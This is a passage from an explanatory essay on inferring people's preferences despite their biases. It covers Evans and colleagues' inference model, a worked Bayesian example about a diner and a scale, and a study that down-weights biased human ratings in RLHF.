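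When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, 54 per cent said the café. The researchers take this as support for their model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Their better evidence comes from asking other people to explain a walk like Alice's in their own words. These people suggested that she didn't know a nearer doughnut shop was open, that she liked the second shop more, or that she gave in to temptation. The same three explanations scored highest in the model.

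Even with a short list of biases, a few observations often fit several explanations, which is better than false certainty. Further evidence can narrow them down, but only if the list is right. Suppose an observer thinks three accounts of the diner's behaviour are equally likely. He assumes that seeing the weight corrects any misjudgement, so she will take 400 grams on both plates if she wants 400, 500 on both if she wants 500, and 400 and then 500 if she wants a full plate. He also assumes that she follows the pattern that matches what she wants 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent. If she takes 400 on both, the probability that she wants 400 rises from a third to 80 per cent. If she does it again, it rises to 97 per cent.

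A second observer also considers a diner who wants 500 grams but holds back when a scale is present, and thinks all four accounts are equally likely. This diner, like the one who wants 400, takes 400 on both plates 80 per cent of the time. After the same two trials, each of these two accounts has only a 49 per cent chance of being true. Further trials with the scale will never separate them. The first observer was much more confident only because he had not considered the diner who holds back.

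Evans and colleagues want future work to test such models against something other than human judgement. When a model's inferences match people's guesses about Alice, the model has probably captured the assumptions people make about each other, but those assumptions may not be true of Alice.

### Discounting people's ratings

Companies that train language models on people's ratings face a similar choice. They usually ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict these ratings, and then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters are biased, the language model learns their biases.

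Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a second language model as a judge to estimate how likely each rating was to reflect a known bias, and gave suspicious ratings less weight. In their main test, three quarters of the ratings favoured a biased answer. A model trained with all ratings weighted equally gave the unbiased answer 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with 67.6 per cent for one trained with the adjusted weights. The gains exceeded 80 percentage points for the kinds of bias that the judge detected most reliably, but were at most 1 point for those where it did little better than guessing.

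Horter and colleagues knew which ratings should count for less because they simulated the ratings using questions whose designers had already marked some answers as biased, as in the Linda problem. They assume that a true preference lies behind each biased rating, and acknowledge that using a model to overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. That risk is greater in matters of taste. A rater who prefers longer answers may be mistaking length for quality or may just like more detail, and her ratings could be the same in both cases.
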